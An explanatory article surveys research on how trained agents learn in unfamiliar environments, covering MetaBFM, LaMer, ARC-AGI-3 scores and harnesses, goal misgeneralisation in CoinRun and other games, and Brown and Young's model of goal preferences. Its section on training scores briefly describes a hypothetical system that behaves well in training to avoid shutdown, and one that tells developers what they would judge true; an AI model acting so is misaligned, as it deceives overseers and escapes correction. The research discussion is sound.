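The agent that failed is MetaBFM, from *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. It addresses a different weakness of meta-training, the need for people to write a reward function for every kind of behaviour they want the agent to learn. MetaBFM learns from such rewards where they exist, and also learns without rewards how to pursue a wide range of possible goals.

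To do this, it describes each state $s$ by a list of learned features $\phi(s)$ and assumes that the reward for any goal is approximately a weighted sum of them,

$$r(s) \approx \phi(s)^\top z.$$

For each list of weights $z$, the agent learns a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible. When it is given a new goal, it estimates $z$ from the rewards it receives. Suppose there are two features, and the agent receives a reward of 2 in a state with features $(1, 0)$ and 3 in a state with features $(0, 1)$. It can infer that $z = (2, 3)$ and predict a reward of 5 in a state with features $(1, 1)$, even if it has never visited that state.

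After training, the same network can work in three modes. In reward-following mode, it behaves like an ordinary meta-trained agent. In exploration mode, it looks for states it hasn't visited. In inference mode, it estimates $z$ and uses the matching policy. The researchers call this mode zero-shot reinforcement learning, although here the agent does practise.

MetaBFM was almost perfect in six ML1 tests and did about as well as an ordinary meta-trained agent on the 45 training skills of ML45. It failed on the five held-out skills in both reward-following and inference modes, and its success rate in inference mode stayed near zero at every setting the researchers tried.

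### Why the two results are hard to compare

The tests differed in ways that could affect the outcome as much as the agents did.

| | METTA | MetaBFM |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the goal | Visible | Hidden |
| Attempts per lifetime in training | 5 | 2 |
| Simulated arm | Sawyer | Franka Panda |
| Training runs | 5 | 1 |
| Success on the five held-out skills | Over 50% | Failure on all five |

The most important difference between METTA and MetaBFM is probably that only METTA could see the goal. METTA observed where the object should end up and had to work out how to move it there, while MetaBFM had to discover both. If an agent cannot yet move an object, the reward gives it little information about where the object should go, so each problem makes the other harder. Najar and colleagues' own pushing test shows that hiding the goal can change which parts of an agent matter.

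A visible goal can't fully explain METTA's success, because the earlier methods that Najar and colleagues tested did much worse even though the goal was visible to them too. But the researchers ran those methods with default settings and limited training, so some might have caught up with more tuning or training.

MetaBFM trained with only two attempts per lifetime, and AdA stopped improving soon after it exceeded the number of attempts it had trained on. MetaBFM's inference mode doesn't have the same limit, since it kept improving on the training skills through 25 attempts. Training with more attempts would therefore be unlikely to fix that mode's performance on the held-out skills, but it might help the reward-following mode, which largely repeated its first attempt.

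A single training run is also weak evidence of a general failure. The clearest way to explain the gap would be to test both agents on the same simulated arm, with the goal visible in some tests and hidden in others.

### New goals with familiar movements

MetaBFM did adapt when the new task required only movements it could already make. The researchers replaced the usual reward in all 50 environments, including the five held-out ones, with a reward for moving the gripper to a hidden point. They chose points near places the agent had visited while exploring. In inference mode, its success rate kept rising well past the second attempt, although its training lifetimes had only two attempts each. In the other two modes, its success rate stayed close to chance.

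A simulated two-legged walker gave the same result. The agent trained on 10,000 randomly varied bodies but was rewarded only for walking forwards. The researchers then gave it new bodies and rewarded it for walking backwards, crouching or walking in a crouch. An ordinary meta-trained agent did not follow the new rewards. MetaBFM's inference mode steadily improved, probably because its training without rewards had already taught it many movements besides walking forwards.

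On walking forwards, though, inference mode did noticeably worse than the ordinary agent, and MetaBFM matched that agent only in reward-following mode. Someone has to choose the mode before the test, and the best choice depends on whether the new goal resembles the ones in training. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* lists this as a limitation and suggests that in practice the agent may need trial tasks or a rule for switching modes while it runs.

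## Do language-model agents learn new environments by trial and error?

A language-model agent reads a description of its situation, usually as text, and writes its next action. It starts with much more general knowledge than AdA or METTA because its underlying model was first trained on an enormous amount of text. Its memory is its context, which can hold a record of its past actions and its own notes and plans. After training, it often gets no numerical reward. An agent asked to buy a pair of shoes, for example, gets no score after each click, so it has to judge its progress from the page.

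A language model's general knowledge makes it harder to detect learning in a new environment. AdA had to learn by experiment which objects combine, because the rules changed from task to task. But a language-model agent that puts an apple in the fridge to cool it may be using knowledge of fridges from its earlier training.

### Why did early agents explore so little?

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* that language-model agents don't explore reliably without substantial help. As evidence, they cite *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024), which tested language models on bandit problems. They also write that agents trained by reinforcement learning often settle on a fixed policy and struggle to adapt it to a new task, citing a 2024 study of exploration in bandits by Allen Nie and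 colleagues.

This is partly because the usual training method rewards each attempt separately. Researchers have since trained language models on the reward from several attempts, as RL² did with recurrent networks. The newest models have also become much better at games that come without instructions.

### Three attempts with a note in between

Jiang and colleagues' method, LaMer, gives a language model up to three attempts at the same task, each from the same starting state. After a failure, the model writes down what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. This reflection and the record of the failed attempt stay in its context. The attempts end as soon as one succeeds.

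The return that training credits to an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)},$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the discounted reward of the whole of a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the number of attempts. The default value of $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ was 0.6, and a success paid 10. If the agent fails once and then succeeds, its actions on the failed attempt earn roughly $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, where ordinary training would give them nothing. Succeeding straight away still earns more, so the agent has no reason to fail on purpose. Training also rewards the written reflection when the next attempt goes well.

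Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion weights, both with this method and, separately, with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same number of attempts per update. They used the puzzle games Sokoban and MineSweeper and a simulated online shop, WebShop. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved within one, two or three attempts.

| | Ordinary, 1 | Ordinary, 2 | Ordinary, 3 | LaMer, 1 | LaMer, 2 | LaMer, 3 |
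|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and WebShop, the ordinary agent did better than LaMer on the first attempt but hardly improved after that. On the second attempt, it solved only 6% of the MineSweeper boards it had failed, while LaMer solved 40% of those it had failed. The ordinary agent behaved rather like Ghosh and colleagues' picture-guessing agent, which kept repeating the same wrong answer.

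Part of LaMer's advantage comes from having a memory, which the ordinary agent in this table lacked. When the researchers gave that agent a memory, its score after three attempts rose to 60.4% in MineSweeper and 47.9% in Sokoban, but fell slightly in WebShop. LaMer still scored higher in all three.

An agent can also raise this kind of score without learning anything, because a board counts as solved if any of the three attempts succeeds. If an agent without memory had a 44.1% chance on every board, and each attempt were independent, it would solve 83% of boards within three attempts. Real boards differ in difficulty, so a real agent would gain less. But LaMer did vary its play more than the ordinary agent, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how it does when its memory is empty on every attempt. Some of the improvement may come from trying something different rather than from learning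 from the last attempt.

The content of the memory clearly matters. Agents that kept only their reflections solved 80.5% of MineSweeper boards, compared with 69.5% for agents that kept only the record of play. In Sokoban the figures were 56.4% and 34.8%. A Sokoban player can see the whole board and the prompt explains the rules, so a failed attempt reveals nothing hidden, and the reflection probably helps by letting the model reason for longer. The MineSweeper result is better evidence of learning because each click uncovers part of a hidden board. Even there, the written reasons may be a poor guide to how the agent chooses. An example reflection in the paper contradicts itself, describing the same cell as not adjacent to any revealed cell and as adjacent to a revealed number.

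### How new is a new household task?

Jiang and colleagues tested transfer to unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house. They trained agents on four kinds of chore and held out two others: putting away two objects, and cooling an object before putting it away. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Chore | Without training | Ordinary training | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object away | 91.9 | 95.5 | 97.7 |
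| Examine an object under a light | 52.9 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Clean and put away | 48.4 | 67.9 | 90.2 |
| Heat and put away | 44.8 | 86.6 | 89.5 |
| Cool and put away (held out) | 42.8 | 58.1 | 81.0 |
| Put two objects away (held out) | 21.2 | 36.0 | 50.2 |

LaMer beat ordinary training by 23 points on cooling and 14 on putting away two objects. But neither chore is very new. Cooling an object takes the same steps as heating one, with a fridge instead of a microwave, and putting away two objects means doing a familiar chore twice. The prompt also lists every action available at each moment, so the agent doesn't have to discover that it can cool things. Kirk and colleagues would call most of this combinatorial interpolation. The untrained model could already do both chores some of the time.

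It is also unclear whether LaMer's advantage is specific to unfamiliar chores, since it was about as large for cleaning, which was in the training set, as for cooling, which was not. The paper gives one success rate per chore without saying how many attempts it covers, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from learning between attempts.

### Learning a world across several tasks

LaMer's agent repeats one task until it succeeds. In practice, an assistant is more likely to face a series of different tasks in the same environment. Chen and colleagues trained a model for this case in *Connect the Dots*. After each task, the model writes a hint, a short text about the environment that it can read during the next task. Training credits each action or hint with the average reward of the current task and all later ones, so the model is rewarded for a hint mainly when it helps with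 later tasks.

In the game with shuffled movement buttons, the agent has to cross a series of frozen lakes while the button arrangement stays the same. An agent that starts next to three holes and doesn't know what each button does has a 75% chance of falling in on its first step. Training can't remove that risk, but an agent that has worked out the buttons can avoid it on later lakes in the same environment.

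Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on sequences of four such tasks. Training raised its success rate from about 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. This is close to the swapped-controls test that would distinguish an agent that can learn from one that can only plan, and the trained model passes it fairly well. However, every training environment also had shuffled buttons, so the model had practised identifying the arrangement and only had to work out which of 24 possible ones it faced.

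A model trained only on frozen lakes also did better in two other simulated worlds, one where it combined elements using unknown recipes and one where it did small jobs on a computer terminal. These gains suggest that a general ability to learn transferred, although in the terminal world the model did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues think the tasks in a sequence had too little in common for a hint to help. The model did improve over repeated attempts at the same terminal task. The researchers advise caution about the terminal result and suspect that the trained habit of using context also helps within a single task.

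They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on three harder problems: finding the equation behind a set of measurements, controlling a system with unknown properties, and finding low-penalty routes across a grid where the penalties are hidden. In the equation problem, the agent never sees its reward, because in practice calculating it would require already knowing the equation. On route-finding, the untrained model did worse on later tasks than on the first, so its own hints and the partly revealed map seem to have hurt it. The trained model's rewards rose over the sequence of tasks in all three problems, and it roughly matched the newer Qwen3.8-Max. But the researchers ran Qwen3.8-Max at low reasoning effort, and their own model had practised all three kinds of problem.

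### Games without instructions

The main public test of learning in unfamiliar environments is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has a few controls, such as direction keys or mouse clicks. The player isn't told what the objects are, what the controls do or how to complete a level. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a game in which patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must be a certain colour and which must not. Clicking a tile changes its colour, and later levels add controls that change several tiles at once.

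People with no instructions solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, though individual players may not have solved every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

A score of 48% doesn't mean completing 48% of the levels either. If a person needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent scores

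$$\min\left(1,\ (h/a)^2\right)$$

for that level, and nothing if it doesn't finish. Twice as many actions as the human figure gives 25%, and ten times as many gives 1%. Later levels count for more. The score therefore penalises exploration as well as clumsy play: an agent that experiments for 30 actions and then solves the level in ten scores 25% if the human figure is 20.

Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, what it keeps from earlier moves and which tools it can use. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. The last column of the table below shows scores with a company's own features for managing memory. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

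| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though both the model and the harness had changed. The rise from Sol to Astra is still very large when both use the standard harness.

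ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, with OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, though it had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. In March, The Decoder said the human baseline used for scoring was the second-best of ten first-time players, which is harder to match than the median. If the scoring has changed, the scores from March and September aren't strictly comparable, but this could explain only a small part of the rise.

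### Does the agent learn during the game?

OpenAI's July experiment was close to a test of wiping an agent's memory. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. In its experiment, OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

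The model clearly relies on what it carries from one move to the next. It is harder to say how much of that is experience of the game, because keeping its reasoning also saves the model from repeating calculations, and the Sokoban agent that stood still for five steps improved through computation alone. Stored material can greatly improve performance. Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features and its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort on the standard harness.

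The notes Astra wrote while playing are more direct evidence. In them it recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves it still planned to make. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and a program that checked its predictions against what happened. An agent that corrects a written model of the rules in this way is learning from its own actions, though a few replays can't show how often it does so.

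ARC-AGI-3 is also easier to learn from than a bandit. Its games always respond to the same action in the same way, so a single observation can show what a button does. An agent needs many pulls to learn that a bandit's arm gives a reward 60% of the time. High scores on these games therefore don't show that agents have overcome the weakness researchers found when testing them on bandits.

### Did the model already know the game?

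ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorise them, but a model can still train on similar games. Suppose a player thinks 1,024 sets of rules are equally likely, and each action rules out half of those that remain. It needs ten actions to find the right set. A player that has played many similar games and considers only 16 sets needs four. Both learn by trial and error, but the second is closer to task identification, and it will do badly if the true rules aren't among its 16.

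When an agent needs few actions, we can't tell from the number of actions alone whether it learned well or started with good prior knowledge. Prior knowledge also gives a person who has played video games for years an advantage over someone who hasn't.

Claude Opus 5 provides the best evidence that prior knowledge matters. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it can't have learned them by playing. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training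 on the same genre of games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

ARC Prize attributes the same model's improvement to stronger reasoning. A model could both reason better and know more games, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about unfamiliar genres. The Witness result supports the prior-knowledge explanation, though it comes from one person's benchmark.

A harness can also contain knowledge about a game. In March, researchers tested Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness, and it scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general features, such as keeping a model's reasoning, that are open to every customer and weren't developed for the test. By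 that standard, Astra's 99.9% is a fair result for the model with its memory system, and it is better evidence than the 62.7% of what such an agent can do in use.

### Do lessons carry over from one game to the next?

An agent that works out one game won't necessarily get better at others. Lehmann and Vahdati tested this by asking models to write and then improve their own harnesses. Each model wrote a first version, played five games with it, and rewrote the code after receiving records of its play. It repeated the play and rewriting once more. The model's weights stayed fixed, so it could retain lessons only in the code. They then scored every version on those five games and on 20 others on which the model had received no feedback. They ran the experiment three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, for a total of 27 runs.

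Before the revisions, average scores were about the same on the five practice games and the other 20. After two revisions, the average had risen by 8.4 points on the practice games but by only 2.8 on the other 20 (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4), so the true average gain on the other 20 could be zero.

The runs behind this average differed widely. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol improved how its harness handled memory and observations, and its score on the 20 games rose from 29 to 54. In another, Sol replaced a chain of model calls with separate calls and a small memory. This cut the cost from about $31 to $7 a game, but the score fell from 44 to 22.

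The models could have kept an earlier version of their code, but they changed it in all 54 revisions. Keeping whichever version did best on the five practice games would have raised the average gain on the other games to 4.5 points and cut the number of runs that ended up worse from 12 to five. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test. Still, the finding suggests that the models were worse at judging their revisions than at producing them.

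The study was too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. Scores from ten runs of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of about four points, and the experiment could reliably detect only average changes of at least about 6.5 points. GPT-6 Astra's harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6, which left little room for improvement. Two revisions also gave the models little opportunity to learn.

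An agent may still learn within a game even when attempts to improve its harness fail. Lehmann and Vahdati cite another 2026 study in which a harness that adapted during each ARC-AGI-3 game improved substantially. The difference makes sense, because a note about what a button does helps immediately in the same game, while a lesson for other games has to leave out details specific to the games it came from.

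### New skills or new combinations?

Some of these results fit the hypothesis that reinforcement learning gives a language model few new skills and mainly teaches it to combine those it acquired in pretraining. On the frozen lake, the model has to press a button, write down what happened and read the note later. An untrained model can presumably do each of these, and training made it combine them more reliably. Jiang and colleagues also found that their untrained model played in more varied ways than either trained version, as one would expect if training mostly selects from behaviours the model already has.

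The hypothesis is hard to test because a model given many attempts can win by luck. Without training, Qwen3-4B won 4.5% of its first attempts at MineSweeper and 8.6% of boards within three attempts. If it had a 4.5% chance on every board and each attempt were independent, it would win 99% of boards within 100 attempts, even if every win were a lucky guess. Giving it 100 attempts to find the winning moves would therefore be a poor test. A better one would use problems that are almost impossible to solve by luck.

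Even if the hypothesis is right, the agents may still learn. ARC Prize describes its games as a test of whether a player can recombine what it knows to make sense of a new situation, and a combination of old skills that reliably uncovers unknown rules is a way of learning. An agent that learns this way should cope with a new environment that needs familiar skills in a new order, but fail in one that needs a skill it lacks. Opus 5 did poorly on the unfamiliar Witness game. If it knew the individual rules but couldn't handle the way the game combined them, this kind of learning may be even more limited.

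## What does an agent pursue in an environment it was not trained on?

An agent can keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, where an agent can earn full reward either by looking for the coin or by running to the end of the level.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested whether agents were pursuing the coin or the end of the level. They trained agents with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agents still dodged enemies, jumped over obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ran straight past the coin.

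These agents pursued the wrong goal but kept their skill, without which they would have died or got stuck. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can bring about very bad outcomes.

An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so the score alone can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeats the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, a small difference that may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent reached the end and jumped up and down there forever, with the coin behind it. With a training method designed to prevent this, the agent got the coin in 65.42% of the test levels.

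When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the tests, and moving it in more levels reduced the misses further. The ordinary levels already varied in layout and enemies, but that variety gave the agents no evidence that the reward came from the coin rather than from reaching the end of the level.

### What had the agent learned to pursue?

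Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as "run to the right", but other descriptions would also fit. For example, the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, the researchers built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals, even though the policy learns from the critic's estimates. A policy might learn the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

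In a maze game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. In another version, the agent trained on mazes with a yellow line as the target and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not rewarded colour over shape or shape over colour, because the target had always been both yellow and a line.

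The keys-and-chests game shows that an agent can also learn to pursue a means as if it were the end. The agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys had no use. The trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

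Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is correlated with the reward in training and is easier to learn than the intended goal. Collecting keys fits this description, because the agent encounters keys more often than it opens chests.

### When does behaviour count as pursuing a goal?

To separate the two kinds of failure mathematically, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $x$ that an agent takes. Under one, the agent is trying to earn some reward $R$. Under the other, it follows some fixed rule $d$ that isn't aimed at anything. The probabilities of the path are

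$$P_{\text{agent}}(x) = \sum_R P(x \mid R)\,P(R), \qquad P_{\text{device}}(x) = \sum_d P(x \mid d)\,P(d).$$

If the reward is low but $P_{\text{agent}}$ is the larger of the two, the policy is pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers tested this in a small grid where each square was a possible goal. When a policy walked to where the goal had been in training, the calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that it was goal-directed. When a policy had memorised one route and got lost from a new starting point, the probability was 6.7%. In larger environments the calculation quickly becomes impractical, and it is hard to say in advance which goals are plausible.

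*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser test that applies to any trained model. A model counts as having a goal in a given setting if it performs the corresponding task well there. A failure in a new setting counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the model can do the intended task there, at least after a little tuning. Otherwise, the model lacks the skill. Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal internally. An agent can therefore misgeneralise without being a mesa-optimiser, and Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments are not evidence of mesa-optimisation.

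### Can an adaptive agent correct its aim?

The CoinRun agents' aim was fixed in their weights. They had no memory and saw only the screen, not the reward, so they could not discover during a test that reaching the end of the level gave no reward.

Some of the agents in earlier sections receive information about their goal as input. AdA receives a coded description of its goal. An RL² agent receives its previous reward at every step, so it can try another bandit arm if one stops giving rewards. Such an agent could in principle detect that it was pursuing the wrong goal and change its behaviour.

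Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had this information and did not use it. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with coloured spheres and has to visit them in an order it doesn't know. It receives a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a program-controlled partner was sometimes present and always visited the spheres in the correct order. The partner could disappear partway through an attempt. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

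The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in an incorrect order. The agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, although its inputs included its past rewards throughout. It scored far below an agent that moved at random. It could still find its way around obstacles, whereas it got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down for comparison.

A likely reason is that training never gave the agent grounds to doubt its partner. Suppose that 1% of training partners had been misleading, and that an agent copying its partner incurred a penalty on 80% of visits with a misleading partner and on 5% with a reliable one. Each penalty would then multiply the odds that the partner was misleading by 16, and three in a row would raise the probability from 1% to about 98%. If every training partner was reliable, the odds start at zero and no number of penalties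 can raise them, so a Bayes-optimal agent for that training distribution would always attribute the penalties to something else.

The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners, which should help, but including a few misleading ones may not be enough. The RL² agent in Laskin and colleagues' experiment kept choosing odd-numbered arms even though the even-numbered ones had been better in one training task in 20. Receiving reward as an input lets an agent correct its aim only if training has taught it to use reward that way. Many agents, such as the language-model agent that buys shoes, also receive no reward once they are in use.

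### Wrong goals from success and from examples

An agent can also create the unfamiliar situation itself. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, and when a monster hits a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. The researchers trained one agent on attempts of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. When they let it play for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields it no longer needed instead of apples. An agent trained on attempts of 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

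Another agent kept updating its weights in a single world that never reset. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. As it got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down, and further learning could not bring them back.

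An agent can learn a wrong goal from examples in its context, just as it can from training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, ten example conversations in which the model worked out a sum after asking the user for the values of two unknowns. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. For a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions were to give the answer once it knew all the values. Every example had included at least one question, so the examples fitted both "ask something, then answer" and the intended task equally well.

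### Why training scores cannot settle the matter

In all these cases the reward was correct, but it was compatible with more than one goal, so an agent with the wrong one could do just as well in training. Shah and colleagues give an extreme example of two imaginary, very capable systems that training scores cannot distinguish. One does what its designers intended. The other has a different goal but behaves well during training so that its designers won't shut it down.

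A related theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. In the paper's example, a system answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check its answers about these measurements, but they have no measurement of sunshine. An honest system says what it believes whether or not they can check. Another system says whatever the developers would judge to be true, which earns the same reward wherever they can check.

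A result about guarantees does not show which of the two systems is more likely to emerge. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their own work has the same gap. Most of their examples were designed to go wrong, so they show that goal misgeneralisation can happen but not how often. To estimate that, researchers need to know which goals training tends to produce.

### Predicting goals from training history

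Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained many agents to find out. Each agent moved through randomly generated eight-by-eight mazes and had to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape. It earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step, with a limit of 200 steps. The object was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, giving 12 possible goals.

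The researchers trained one agent on each goal. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black goal, leaving out blue because the network responds to it much as it does to red. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. Each stage lasted three million steps.

For the tests, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs, and every agent played 100 mazes with each pair. Each training maze had contained only one object, so the agents had never had to choose between two.

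### Were the choices consistent?

The agents might have chosen erratically. To test this, Brown and Young gave every object a score $V$ for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses object $A$ over object $B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}.$$

If an agent chooses $A$ over $B$ 73% of the time and $B$ over $C$ 73% of the time, this formula implies it should choose $A$ over $C$ 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that chose $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$.

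The researchers calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.7% of cases, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

The agents' preferences were thus fairly orderly in situations that training had never covered. This doesn't show that they had anything like an internal ranking, because an agent that chose whatever looked most like its old target would also choose consistently.

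### What shaped the preferences?

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, the weakest. But this depended on the training object. The agent trained on a red cross strongly favoured crosses, while the one trained on a red diamond favoured red things and showed little preference for diamonds.

Langosco and colleagues' maze agent put colour first, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. Both teams trained on images with the same algorithm, PPO, so there seems to be no general rule that agents favour shape over colour. Brown and Young expect their own result to depend on the kind of image-processing network they used.

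Goals learned early in training persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, although the second stage did not reward this preference. Someone who knew only about the second stage would have predicted the agent's choices badly.

Early goals could also stop later ones from forming. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross. It already went towards red things, so it could succeed in the second stage without learning much about crosses, and its preference for red grew stronger instead. Reversing the order of two goals could change the final preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but it made little difference if they shared none.

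### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young turned these patterns into a method for predicting an agent's preferences from its training history, which they call latent policy gradients. In place of a network with 4.8 million weights, it simulates the training of just ten numbers, $w$, as many as there are colours and shapes. If $\phi$ lists an object's features, with 1 for each feature it has and 0 for the others, the object's value is

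$$v = \phi \cdot S w.$$

The matrix $S$ controls how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects others. In the simplest case, the simulated agent reaches its goal with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, and training raises

$$J = p + \tau\, h(p).$$

Here $h(p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half, so the second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and $\tau$ sets how strong this effect is. The gradient of $J$ is zero when $v = 1/\tau$. Training on a goal therefore raises its value until it reaches $1/\tau$ and then stops. If the value before training was $v_0$, the change in $w$ is

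$$\Delta w = \frac{1/\tau - v_0}{\lVert S^\top \phi \rVert^2}\, S^\top \phi.$$

The numerator explains why an early goal can block a later one. If the agent already values some feature of the new goal, $v_0$ is high and the agent has less left to learn.

A rough calculation with the fitted numbers shows the effect. $\tau$ was 0.698, so each goal's value rises to 1.43. The relative learning speeds were about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 8.9 for crosses. If all values start at zero and features don't affect one another, each stage divides the value the goal still lacks between its two features in proportion to their learning speeds.

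| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

This simplified version reproduces what the researchers saw. The agent trained on a red diamond values red more than diamonds, and the one trained on a red cross values crosses more than red. After both stages, the agent still values diamonds, values red more than before, and values crosses less than half as much as an agent trained on the red cross alone.

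### How good are the predictions?

The full method has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. It correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in 87.7% of clear cases when the calculation included mazes where the agent reached neither object, and in 79.0% when it left them out. Both figures come from the data the researchers used to set the 57 numbers.

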